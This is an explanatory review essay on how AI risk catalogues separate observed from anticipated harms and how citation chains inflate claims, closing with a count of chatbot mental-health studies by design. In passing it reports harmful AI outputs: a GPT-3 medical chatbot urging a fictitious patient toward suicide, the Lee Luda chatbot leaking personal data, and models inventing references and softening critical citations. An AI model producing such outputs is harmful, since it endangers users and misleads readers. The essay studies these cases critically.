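# Separating anticipated from observed harms in AI risk catalogues

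## What risk catalogues list, and how they mark whether a harm has happened

Conversational AI is software that converses with people in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples, and many companion apps, customer-service chats and mental-health tools work the same way. Nearly all of them now run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT alone had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 700 million in August 2025.

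A risk catalogue is a published list or taxonomy of harms that AI systems have caused or might cause. A typical entry has a name ("overreliance", "privacy leaks", "manipulation"), a paragraph of description and a few citations. Researchers, companies and public bodies write catalogues for regulators who must decide what a law should cover, and for developers who want a checklist before a release.

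A harm is observed if someone has documented at least one real case, and anticipated if someone has argued that it is possible or likely but no case has been documented. Both belong in a catalogue, since dangers should be listed before they hurt anyone. But catalogues usually present both kinds in the same way, so readers have to check the citations to find out which harms have happened. It is hard to tell from the catalogues alone how much of the literature on conversational AI is based on cases and data, and how much on arguments that authors have adopted from one another.

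### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, compared more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws before settling on its definitions. The resulting paper, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), defines risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be, so a chemical plant poses more risk in a crowded district than in an empty one. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to actual harm. The harm may be to people's physical or psychological health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

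An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Hazards can lie in a system's design, its training or the setting in which it operates. A chatbot that tends to agree with whatever its user writes is a hazard even if it has not yet harmed anyone. Near misses also count as hazards.

Perset and Aranda use "harm" as an umbrella term for potential and actual harm, so someone who follows their usage can write about "the harms of chatbots" and mean things that have never happened. One of the eleven dimensions they suggest for classifying a harm, "materialisation", distinguishes the two by marking the harm as potential or actual. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes a similar item, "level of risk materialization", among seven features for comparing reporting systems.

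Hoffmann and Frase (2023), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), make much the same distinction in different terms in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, which followed a year in which CSET annotated about 100 incidents. A harm event is a case in which harm definitely occurred. A harm issue is a case in which harm did not occur but reasonably could have, and a near-miss is a harm issue in which it almost did. Their example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near-miss. If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue because the same fault could injure someone later.

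The OECD and CSET set different standards for causation. The OECD's is looser, covering harms that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly". CSET's Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events from the system to the harm, and the harm must be one that would not have occurred without the system's behaviour, though the system need not be the only cause. Suppose a man in a long depression talks to a chatbot for weeks and then kills himself. An indirect contribution from the chatbot is enough to make this an AI incident under the OECD's wording, whereas CSET's requires someone to judge that he would otherwise have lived.

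Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or property damage, from intangible harm, which an outsider cannot directly observe. Their annotators seldom disagreed about deaths but often disagreed about intangible cases. In one such case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, others emotional distress to the fans or the referee. When CSET applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, it kept the distinction between events and issues for tangible harm. It dropped the distinction for intangible harm because the line was less clear and the reports often lacked the detail to draw it. Psychological harm is intangible, but it was not one of the three intangible types CSET recorded. That version of the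 scheme therefore has no separate entry for distress or emotional dependence, which are much of what people fear from chatbots, and no way to mark whether either has actually happened. It does still separate actual from potential harm for suicide and injury, which are tangible.

The same situation can therefore go under different names:

| Situation | Perset and Aranda, for the OECD | Hoffmann and Frase, for CSET | AI Incident Database |
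|---|---|---|---|
| Someone came to harm | AI incident | harm event | AI incident |
| Harm nearly happened | AI hazard | near-miss, a kind of harm issue | AI incident |
| Harm could plausibly happen | AI hazard | harm issue | AI issue |

In the database, an "incident" is an alleged harm or near harm, so an event listed as an incident may not have harmed anyone.

### Four claims inside one

Take the claim that chatbots encourage self-harm. It sounds like a single statement, and people argue about it as if it were, but it contains at least four:

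1. Capability: a model can produce a reply that encourages self-harm.
2. Occurrence: models produce such replies in conversations with real users.
3. Harm: a user who received such a reply came to harm.
4. Cause: the reply brought the harm about, and with a different reply the user would have escaped it.

Each of these can be true while the next is false, and each needs evidence of its own.

One test is enough to show that a model can produce a harmful output. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which medical practitioners tested a medical chatbot based on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. When they asked whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, the chatbot answered "I think you should". The practitioners observed that reply, but the patient did not exist, so nobody could come to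 harm, and we cannot tell from the exchange whether any real patient ever received such an answer. The result also applies only to the model they tested, and a later model may behave better or worse.

Showing that a behaviour occurs in ordinary use requires records of conversations that people had for their own reasons. A study by a group at Microsoft illustrates how this differs from evidence that models are capable of a behaviour, although it does not cover encouragement of self-harm. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts meant to draw out eight worrying behaviours, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. They ran the prompts on current models, collected 47,062 replies and labelled each reply for each behaviour. Of these labels, 2.7 percent were positive, which shows that current models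 can produce such behaviours. The percentage does not estimate how common the behaviours are in ordinary use, and Akpinar and colleagues warn against reading it that way, because they designed the prompts to provoke the behaviours.

They then trained detectors on this material and ran them over several collections of naturalistic conversations between people and chatbots. The detectors flagged replies there too, most often for claims of consciousness or emotion, which is evidence that the behaviour occurs. The team hand-checked a share of the flagged replies, which gave it some idea of how often a flag was right. It could not tell how widespread the behaviour was because it never drew a representative sample of all replies.

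The study deliberately excludes harm to the user. An affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless once but harmful by the fortieth repetition, and its effect may differ from person to person. A company's conversation logs do not contain the facts about a user needed to tell whether that user is worse off. Establishing harm requires following up on the person through an interview, medical record, coroner's file or repeated questionnaires.

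Establishing that AI caused a harm is harder still. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, so the conversation may not have caused the harm that follows it. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the same problem with a driverless metro train that crashed into a wall in Delhi in 2017. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check, so CSET does not count the crash as AI harm. It does count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the model in Uber's self-driving car was poor at recognising people as pedestrians when they crossed outside a crossing. Investigators can take a train or a car apart and reconstruct what each component did, but they have no comparable way to find out how a person's last month would have gone with a different chatbot.

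An editor who writes "observed" beside "chatbots encourage self-harm" could mean any of the four. This confusion occurs in practice, including in the first major catalogue of language-model risks to use such labels.

### The marks of 2021

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began their catalogue in autumn 2020 and completed it in summer 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They gathered risks from several research fields, civil-society analyses and news reports, and added some from their own experience. They left out harms from training models and risks that depend on capabilities several years away. The catalogue lists 21 risks in six areas, each with a description, any examples they had, and a mark showing whether the harm had been observed or was only anticipated.

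A risk counts as "observed" if it has already occurred, and as "anticipated" if researchers have yet to demonstrate that it occurs in the real world. Each entry opens with one of two stock phrases. An observed risk is described as "a well-documented problem" that needs mitigation and tools to measure models against benchmarks. An anticipated risk is described as needing more analysis of how likely it is and when it deserves serious concern. Eleven risks are marked as observed and ten as anticipated.

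| Area | Marked "observed" | Marked "anticipated" |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from poor information, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
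| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes through an implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance or unsafe use; exploiting users' trust |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental cost of operating models; unequal access to benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative economies |

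With a few exceptions, the harms listed as observed are those a researcher could measure in 2021 by prompting a model and reading its output, such as bias, abusive language, false statements and leaked data. Fraud and surveillance, which are listed as anticipated, require a criminal or a government to act first.

Three of the 21 risks are specific to conversational agents, the catalogue's term for systems that engage a user in dialogue. Two of these are marked "anticipated". One is overreliance. People who see a chatbot as human-like may overrate its competence and trust it where they should not, for instance as a therapist. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave more credence to information from more human-like chatbots, but they call research on human interaction with powerful language agents sparse. The other is exploiting users' trust to extract private information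 or steer what they think. The third risk, promoting harmful stereotypes, is marked "observed". An assistant might do this by presenting itself as a compliant woman. The evidence includes a study of five voice assistants in South Korea, all of which had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that few of the dialogue tools then on the market used language models.

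The marks do not consistently follow any one of the four claims. For the stereotypes, "observed" means that products on sale presented themselves in this way. The entry contains only expressions of concern about whether anyone came to think less of women as a result. The exploitation of trust is marked "anticipated", although Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who talked to a human-like chatbot disclosed more private information than people who talked to a machine-like one.

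The entry on material harm from false or poor information is marked "observed", but its one worked example is the fictitious patient, followed by a sentence about what would happen "if patients took this advice to heart". The entry's other sources support statements about what wrong traffic rules or wrong dosages could or may lead to. The example shows only that a model can give such advice, so on this evidence the harm was anticipated in 2021.

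The entry on leading users to unethical or illegal acts is also marked "observed", with even weaker support. The evidence is that GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of what people had done, and that it and other models failed to predict human moral judgements. Neither finding involves users or advice given to them.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Cheaper and more effective disinformation is marked "anticipated", yet Weidinger and colleagues write that faking majority opinion, one form of this risk, "has already manifested" in bogus submissions to government consultations. Their example is the 2017 American consultation on net neutrality, which automated submissions overwhelmed. Simpler bots probably did this, years before models like GPT-3 existed. If so, the harm had been observed but its production by language models was only anticipated,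 and a single mark cannot record both.

Some entries fit the word "observed" more fully. The South Korean company ScatterLab released a chatbot called Lee Luda that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and a class-action lawsuit followed. The details belonged to real people, the product was in use, and the disclosure can be clearly traced to the training data. Yet the Lee Luda case and the fictitious patient case are both labelled "observed" and described with the same stock phrase.

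The scheme is defensible because its purpose was to sort risks by what to do next. A developer whose chatbot tells an invented patient to die should fix it without waiting for it to say the same to a real patient. For that decision, it is enough to know that the chatbot can produce such a response. But later readers may take "observed" to mean that people were injured.

### After 2021: more entries, fewer marks

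Few compilers seem to separate observed from anticipated harms. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) compare 14 earlier taxonomies in a table with a column for distinctive features. Only one row, for a peer-reviewed version of the Weidinger taxonomy, has the entry "Observed vs anticipated risks", though the text also credits CSET with separating potential from realised harm. They designed their own taxonomy, which has nine main categories and 69 subcategories, using more than 1,500 cases from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. This ties it to real cases much more closely than a literature search would, but it doesn't mark each entry as observed or anticipated. The repository also includes "issues" as well as incidents, so a case in it does not necessarily involve anyone being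 harmed.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project published in the journal *Patterns*, is the most ambitious attempt to bring the catalogues together. The team searched databases and preprint servers, followed citations in both directions and asked experts for suggestions. They narrowed 17,288 records to 43 documents, and further recommendations up to December 2025 brought the total to 74: 26 preprints, 25 peer-reviewed articles, 15 reports and 8 conference papers. Each document had to propose its own classification of AI risks. The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping as close as it could to the original wording.

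Two taxonomies organise the collection. The causal taxonomy has three fields. "Entity" records whether the source document attributes the risk to an AI system (42 percent of coded risks) or to humans (38 percent). The rest are ambiguous or arise from the interaction of the two. "Intent" records whether the outcome was expected (35 percent) or unexpected (35 percent). "Timing" has the values pre-deployment (13 percent), post-deployment (62 percent) and other (25 percent). The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For example, overreliance on chatbots has a subdomain under human-computer interaction, and advice that encourages dangerous acts falls under exposure to toxic content.

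The "timing" field records whether a risk arises before or after an AI system is released, not whether the harm has ever occurred. Filtering the database for post-deployment risks therefore doesn't produce a list of things that have gone wrong in use. The category includes both a chatbot in service leaking bank details and a seizure of power by a future AI system that nobody has built.

Neither final taxonomy distinguishes observed from anticipated risks. This is a little surprising, because Slattery and colleagues based the domain taxonomy on a 2022 version of Weidinger's, partly for its completeness and partly because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their review. They kept its six areas with some changes and added a seventh, on the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Their form for extracting risks recorded bibliographic details, the names and descriptions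 of categories and subcategories, and page numbers, but not the kind of evidence behind an entry.

Slattery and colleagues did not require evidence that a harm had happened before including it. They adopted a definition of risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", so a source document only had to describe something that could happen. They excluded documents that covered a single sector or a single category of risk, and left individual risks uncoded when the description was too vague or did not describe a risk.

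They acknowledge this, writing that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks", and they say the field still needs to assess likelihood and severity. They also had a good reason for the omission. Their method was to code risks as each source presented them, and if a source didn't indicate whether a harm had occurred, a coder would have had to investigate. Doing that for 1,725 entries would be a different and far larger project.

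The figure of 1,725 counts categories and subcategories in documents. The same risk can fill several rows, because the collection includes Weidinger's taxonomy along with closely related ones. Slattery and colleagues report that more than three quarters of the documents discuss the safety and failures of AI systems, while 3 percent discuss the welfare of AI systems. These percentages reflect which topics the frameworks cover and don't depend on whether any of the harms have happened.

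Chen and colleagues came closer to recording evidence. They narrowed 1,986 records to 200 papers and coded each for factors including the severity and prevalence of the harm. But their taxonomy can put findings and forecasts in the same paragraph, with only the verbs to distinguish them. In the passage on labour, psychologists "document" symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress among workers who filter violent text, while economists "warn" that the cost of computing power is concentrating research in a handful of companies. A reader who copies both harms into a new list will probably leave out the verbs and so lose the distinction.

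The paper's introduction contains a similar but larger slip. It names the AI Risk Repository, along with the AI Incident Database, as an example of "real-world incident repositories" that had indexed over a thousand AI failures by mid-2025. But the Repository lists risks that people have written about, rather than incidents. MIT runs a separate *AI Incident Tracker*, which draws on reports in the AI Incident Database.

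## How a claim gains authority by being repeated

When a reader copies "economists warn" into a new list as a plain fact, the claim starts to look stronger than its evidence. Suppose a psychologist interviews twelve people who sleep badly and writes that late-night conversations with a chatbot could be making their insomnia worse. Two years later, someone writes a review of chatbot harms with ninety short entries, and the one on sleep reads "chatbots worsen insomnia" and cites the psychologist. Later authors writing about sleep cite the review because it is recent and comprehensive. A newcomer then finds thirty papers in agreement and assumes that the matter is settled, even though the only evidence is still the twelve interviews and the psychologist wrote only that chatbots could be making insomnia worse.

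The sentence about insomnia is now a recycled claim, one that many papers repeat but whose citations lead back to one primary source (the paper or record where the data or argument first appeared). Only the reviewer did anything clearly wrong, because the later authors followed normal practice in trusting a review.

### A muscle disease and 242 papers

The classic study of this process comes from neurology. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined the belief that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis. At least 200 journal articles had stated this as likely or established. Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for every English-language paper that addressed the belief, and found 242. He recorded what each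 paper stated and which papers it cited in support, which gave him a network of 675 citations.

He compared ten papers in the network that reported experiments on the question. Four supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

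Greenberg calls this citation bias. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the bias. One of those two papers received no further citations from the laboratory's members, though they cited other experimental papers on the protein 104 times.

He uses "amplification" for the growth of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it. He measured it by counting citation paths. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view ended with 21 citations and 28 paths. A single review with no experiments lay on 63 percent of all the paths. The path counts overstate the imbalance, since paths multiply in any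 literature whose papers cite one another heavily. But the citation counts were also lopsided, at 636 to 21, even though most of the ten experimental papers supported the critical view.

Greenberg then altered the network on a computer so that every supportive statement also cited the critical papers available at the time. He recalculated which papers counted as authorities, using a method similar to how search engines rank web pages, and found that five of the six neglected papers now qualified.

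His last group of distortions is "invention", in which citation creates a fact that no experiment established. It has several varieties:

| Greenberg's term | What an author does | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation transmutation | Turns a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | A remark that protein deposits "may represent early changes" became a statement that they come first |
| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but changes its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirming the belief; it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients |
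| Dead-end citation | Cites a paper that does not address the claim | Nine of the 37 citations for the idea that the protein comes first |
| Back-door invention | Cites a conference abstract as if it were a full paper | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

Greenberg also lists title invention, in which a paper's title announces an experimental result that the paper does not contain.

He suggests some reasons why such a belief can last. A laboratory that finds nothing has little more to write, so negative results stop being discussed. Authors may also find it easier to publish and win grants if they accept the prevailing view. Of nine proposals he obtained that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, eight contained citation bias or invention. He did not test whether the belief about the protein was true, and he acknowledges that people can reasonably read the same sentence differently.

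We can't tell how common the pattern is from one belief chosen by one neurologist, but others have since found it elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes a similar analysis of 51 follow-up studies. These studies cited one another freely, while a paper that questioned whether the operation worked received two citations.

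Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, did the same on a larger scale. They traced two figures through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops, and that it takes 70 percent of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Between 60 and 80 percent of the citation paths ended in a document that had no data or did not contain the figure.

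Puy and colleagues also found that claims, at least numerical ones, can lose or gain hedges as they are repeated, which complicates the insomnia story. A hedged figure ("approximately 70%") became an exact one along 9 percent of the paths, but along about 8 percent an author added a hedge that the source did not have. None of these researchers picked their claims at random, so we cannot infer from their results what share of all scientific claims spread this way.

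### Citation chains in AI ethics

Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, made a similar complaint about writing on AI. His review covers systems that produce text, images, audio or video, not just chatbots. He searched Google Scholar, two other paper collections and an AI search engine for work published from 2021 onwards. The search returned 1,674 results, or 1,120 without duplicates. Of these, 162 met his criteria, and he added 17 more from reference lists and later monitoring. He labelled every passage in the 179 papers that made an ethical point, and grouped the results into 378 issues in 19 topics. He then ranked the topics by how much the literature discusses them, with fairness first and safety second.

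A ranking of that kind measures attention, which recycled claims attract. Hagendorff himself warns that risks are "in some cases bloated up by unsubstantiated claims", and he blames citation chains and the popularity they create. He develops three examples, some stronger than others.

Hagendorff's best example is the claim that language models can help people make pathogens. Many publications repeat it, but when he traced their citations, he found only a handful of experiments. In his judgement, these could not show that a model helps more than an ordinary search engine. That was in early 2024, and researchers have produced more evidence since.

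The example about privacy is weaker. Many papers state that models leak personal information, and Hagendorff answers that models are notably bad at connecting such information to the right person, which he thinks a real privacy violation requires. But even if models are usually bad at this, the Lee Luda chatbot had already done it to real people.

Hagendorff makes a different complaint about carbon emissions. He accepts that training and running these models emits a lot of carbon dioxide, but objects that authors leave out a comparison in which AI systems emit less than humans doing the same tasks. If he is right, the emissions claim needs context, but data do support it.

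He also lists cyberattacks, manipulation and lost jobs as areas where evidence was sparse or missing. One of the works he cites for the worry about jobs is a 2022 version of the Weidinger catalogue. The 2021 version had labelled its entry on inequality and worse jobs "anticipated", but an author who repeats the worry with only a citation omits that label.

Hagendorff concludes that much of the literature is "predominantly echoing previous publications". His impression deserves some weight because he had just read 179 papers closely. But he does not count how many of the 378 issues rest on recycled claims, so his review establishes that the pattern occurs in AI ethics without measuring how common it is.

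### How to trace a claim

One person with access to the papers can take that measurement for a single claim in a few days. The following procedure borrows from Greenberg and from Puy and colleagues.

1. Write the claim down exactly. "Chatbots can encourage self-harm" and "chatbots have caused self-harm" need separate searches.
2. Collect papers that state it. If there are hundreds, draw a random sample, because the top search results will favour papers that many people have already cited.
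3. In each paper, find the source cited for that sentence. Open it, find the matching passage and see whom it cites in turn. Continue until the trail stops. The last document is the root.
4. Class each root as data, argument or dead end. It counts as data if it reports a measurement or a documented case that bears on the claim, and as argument if it gives reasons without new data. It is a dead end if it does not contain the claim, or asserts it with neither reasons nor data.
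5. Merge roots that are not independent, such as two articles about the same participants.
6. Divide the number of independent primary sources by the number of citing papers.

Here is the insomnia claim again, with invented numbers. Forty papers state that chatbots worsen insomnia, and each cites one source for it.

| Where the trail ends | Citing papers | Class of root | Independent primary sources |
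|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve interviews (24 papers arrive through the review, 4 directly) | 28 | Data | 1 |
| A second article about the same twelve people | 5 | Data | 0 |
| An essay arguing that a lively chatbot would keep people awake | 4 | Argument | 1 |
| A study of exam results that never mentions sleep | 3 | Dead end | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 2 |

The forty papers draw on two independent sources, a ratio of 0.05. Only one of those sources is data, so counting data alone lowers the ratio to 0.025. Although 33 of the 40 papers lead back to data, they all lead back to the same twelve interviews, so giving the count without mentioning this would be falsely reassuring.

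The ratio is easy to misuse. A large, careful trial cited by 500 papers scores 0.002, and its score falls each time another paper cites it, even though the quality of the trial hasn't changed. The ratio should therefore always appear with the number of studies and the number of papers citing them, because a phrase like "one interview study, forty papers" is hard to misread.

Following citations backwards also misses work that nobody cited. A reader who started from typical papers on the muscle disease and followed their citations to experiments would nearly always have reached the four supportive papers. Greenberg found the six critical ones because he collected everything on the subject, cited or not. Anyone who traces a claim should therefore also search separately for primary studies on the same question.

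### Where the 16 percent comes from

A statistic about mental-health chatbots gives an example of tracing a claim to its source. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested how four large language models (LLMs) handle scripted exercises from psychotherapy. They write in the introduction, "Only 16% of LLM-based chatbot interventions have undergone rigorous clinical efficacy testing", and open the abstract with nearly the same words. For the figure, they cite a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues.

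Hua and colleagues reviewed 160 studies of mental-health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them by the chatbot's technology and the type of testing. Bench testing, the most basic type, checks whether the software works. Pilot feasibility testing checks whether people will use it, and clinical efficacy testing measures whether their symptoms improve. Of the studies of LLM chatbots, 16 percent tested clinical efficacy and 77 percent were still at an early stage of validation. Across all 160 studies, 47 percent tested efficacy.

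So the number has a real source, and Suhas and colleagues copied it correctly. But the sentence around it changed in a few ways.

Hua and colleagues counted studies, but when the claim was repeated, these became "interventions". If researchers put one chatbot through three bench tests and a clinical trial, only a quarter of the studies would test efficacy, even though the only intervention had been tested for it. The share of interventions tested for efficacy could therefore be higher or lower than 16 percent, depending on how the studies are spread across chatbots.

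The word "rigorous" is also new. Hua and colleagues define efficacy testing as measuring symptom reduction, which a study can do badly. Adding "rigorous" makes the 16 percent appear to have passed a test of quality.

The dates disappeared too. The count stops in 2024, but "have undergone" makes it sound current as of April 2026. In the paragraph before, Suhas and colleagues describe a 2025 trial of the chatbot Therabot, with 210 participants, that came too late for the review.

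Later in the same paper, they state more carefully that efficacy was tested in 50 percent of studies of rule-based chatbots, which follow a script, and 16 percent of studies of LLM-based ones. *Cloze* (2026), which introduces a platform for research on conversations between people and AI, repeats the 16 percent as a share of the LLM studies in a review of 160 studies, and includes the years. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review from May 2026, keeps the word "studies" but leaves out the years. It also places the figure at the end of its own results on the quality of 27 studies, where a hurried reader could take it for a new finding. If someone then cites that review for the 16 percent, the figure will appear to have a second source.

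These are small changes, and none of them makes the number badly wrong. The larger risk is in what people use it to support. Hua and colleagues counted tests of benefit, so the 16 percent does not show whether a chatbot that nobody has tested for benefit is harmful, useless or quite good. If a catalogue cited it under "harm to users in distress", a reader who followed the citation would find real data about research practice but none about harm.

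The same opening sentence in the abstract contains a figure that later authors could misreport more seriously. Suhas and colleagues write that simulations reveal psychological deterioration "in over one-third of cases". In those simulations, software played vulnerable people, and the researchers scored its condition on psychiatric scales. If a later author drops their word "simulations", the figure will seem to mean that over a third of real users deteriorated.

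### When a language model chooses the references

Many researchers now use language models to draft text and suggest references, which could weaken or strengthen these habits. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how models cite when they choose the references. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They gave a model the sentences on either side of each gap, the section heading, some details of the paper and the number of works originally cited, then asked it to write a replacement sentence and propose real papers to cite. They tested six models this way. A separate model labelled each human-written or machine-written sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

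Human authors wrote contrasting citations 19 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 to 17.2 percent for the models. Where a human had written a contrasting sentence, the model's version kept the contrast in only 35 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the model, and turned it into an endorsement in 12.5 to 31 percent. The models changed support to contrast in under 8 percent of cases.

The papers the models proposed also had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. For contrasting citations the gap was much smaller, and it reversed for two models. When the team gave one model, GPT-5.1, live web search, the tone of its citations hardly changed.

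A preference for famous papers and a reluctance to cite critically resemble the habits that sustained the muscle-disease belief. An assistant with these habits, asked in 2007 for a reference on beta amyloid in muscle, would probably have suggested the popular review. Some of its other suggestions might not have led to a real paper. Liu and colleagues matched 87 percent of the human authors' references to a record in a large database of publications, but only 40 to 82 percent of the models' references, and they attribute the gap to invented or garbled references.

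The models did better than human authors at avoiding self-citation. Between 7 and 10 percent of human citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, against at most 1.6 percent for any model. In Greenberg's network, four reviews from a single research group lay on 95 percent of the citation paths. A tool without a bias toward colleagues' work might have spread the citations more widely.

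It is uncertain how much of this reaches published papers. The models filled each gap without a researcher, who could have rejected a suggestion or looked for a better one. Several of the models were old when the study came out. The papers all come from one field, and the study did not examine claims about AI harm specifically. The study gives a reason to check references that a model has proposed, but it does not show that AI-assisted writing has already made this literature more repetitive.

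### Repetition is not the fault

One might object that this criticism treats ordinary scholarship as a fault. Reviews exist to repeat earlier work, no one can reread every primary study before writing a paragraph of background, and a claim may be widely repeated because it is correct.

Greenberg accepts that many widely repeated claims in medicine rest on sound data, and that authors often repeat them because they reasonably trust their colleagues. He does not object to citing reviews in general, and calls it amplification only when an author cites one to support experimental results that somebody else reported. A good systematic review also adds its own assessment of the evidence. The reviewers look for all the relevant studies, including inconvenient ones, and report how many they found and how far they trust them. Citing that assessment is different from citing a sentence in the review's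 introduction.

A claim may be true even if its original source contains no data. If that source offers an argument instead, the harm is anticipated, and a catalogue can keep listing it as anticipated for as long as the argument holds up. It is a mistake to reclassify the harm as "observed" because many people have cited it.

The pattern of citations to a number reveals little about whether it is correct. The claims that irrigation accounts for 70 percent of water withdrawals and 40 percent of crops both spread for decades on very little data. After tracing the two numbers, Puy and colleagues recalculated them from the available data, running many simulations to allow for the uncertainty. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45 to 90 percent, with most results between 70 and 85, so the 70 percent figure is plausible and perhaps a little low. Its share of crops, which they estimated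 from grain, ranged from 18 to 50 percent. Four fifths of those simulations fell below 40 percent, so that figure is probably too high.

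## How much of the research on chatbots and mental health contains data

Tracing claims one at a time is too slow for a whole literature. A rougher method is to sort the papers on a subject by what their authors did and count those that contain data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 articles. By its labels, about a third are conceptual, meaning that they argue or review without presenting new data. At most half contain new data about people who use chatbots.

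### From 3,137 records to 119 articles

Diel and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without pooling the results into one estimate. In September 2025, they searched ACM, IEEE, PubMed, Science.gov and Google Scholar, taking only the first 500 results from Google Scholar. They combined terms for chatbots, such as "ChatGPT" and "conversational agent", with terms such as "harm", "distress" and "trauma". In early November, they followed up reference lists and ran further searches by hand. After removing duplicates, they had 3,137 records.

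An article qualified if it focused on chatbots that run on large language models and on harm to mental health, whether measured or only possible. Preprints could qualify too. Three raters screened the records and kept 119. One of them then sorted the articles into five groups by topic, and the other two checked the result:

- general conceptual work on many harms at once (32 articles)
- mental health support, meaning empirical studies of how chatbots answer people who seek help and how those people fare (29)
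- cognitive overreliance, or handing mental work such as essay writing to a chatbot (15)
- AI dependence, which covers emotional attachment and compulsive use (36)
- "AI psychosis", the possible link between chatbots and delusions (7)

Each article is counted in only one group. A conceptual article about dependence or psychosis is counted in that group instead of the first, so the total number of conceptual articles is higher than 32.

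The three raters also classified each article's evidence by study design and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. Some articles received more than one label.

### The count by design

In a vignette study, researchers send a chatbot scripted messages and grade its replies. In a benchmark, they do the same with a fixed set of test questions. In a correlational study, they measure two things, such as how much people use chatbots and how lonely they are, and check whether the two are related, without changing either.

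| Design | General conceptual | Support | Overreliance | Dependence | Psychosis | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 32 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| Vignette or benchmark | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Review of other studies | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Interviews | 0 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Analysis of forum posts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Patients' conversations with chatbots | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
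| Case report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Survey | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Correlational | 0 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 0 | 24 |
| Correlational, over time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiment or quasi-experiment | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Total labels | 32 | 33 | 17 | 40 | 7 | 129 |
| Total articles | 32 | 29 | 15 | 36 | 7 | 119 |

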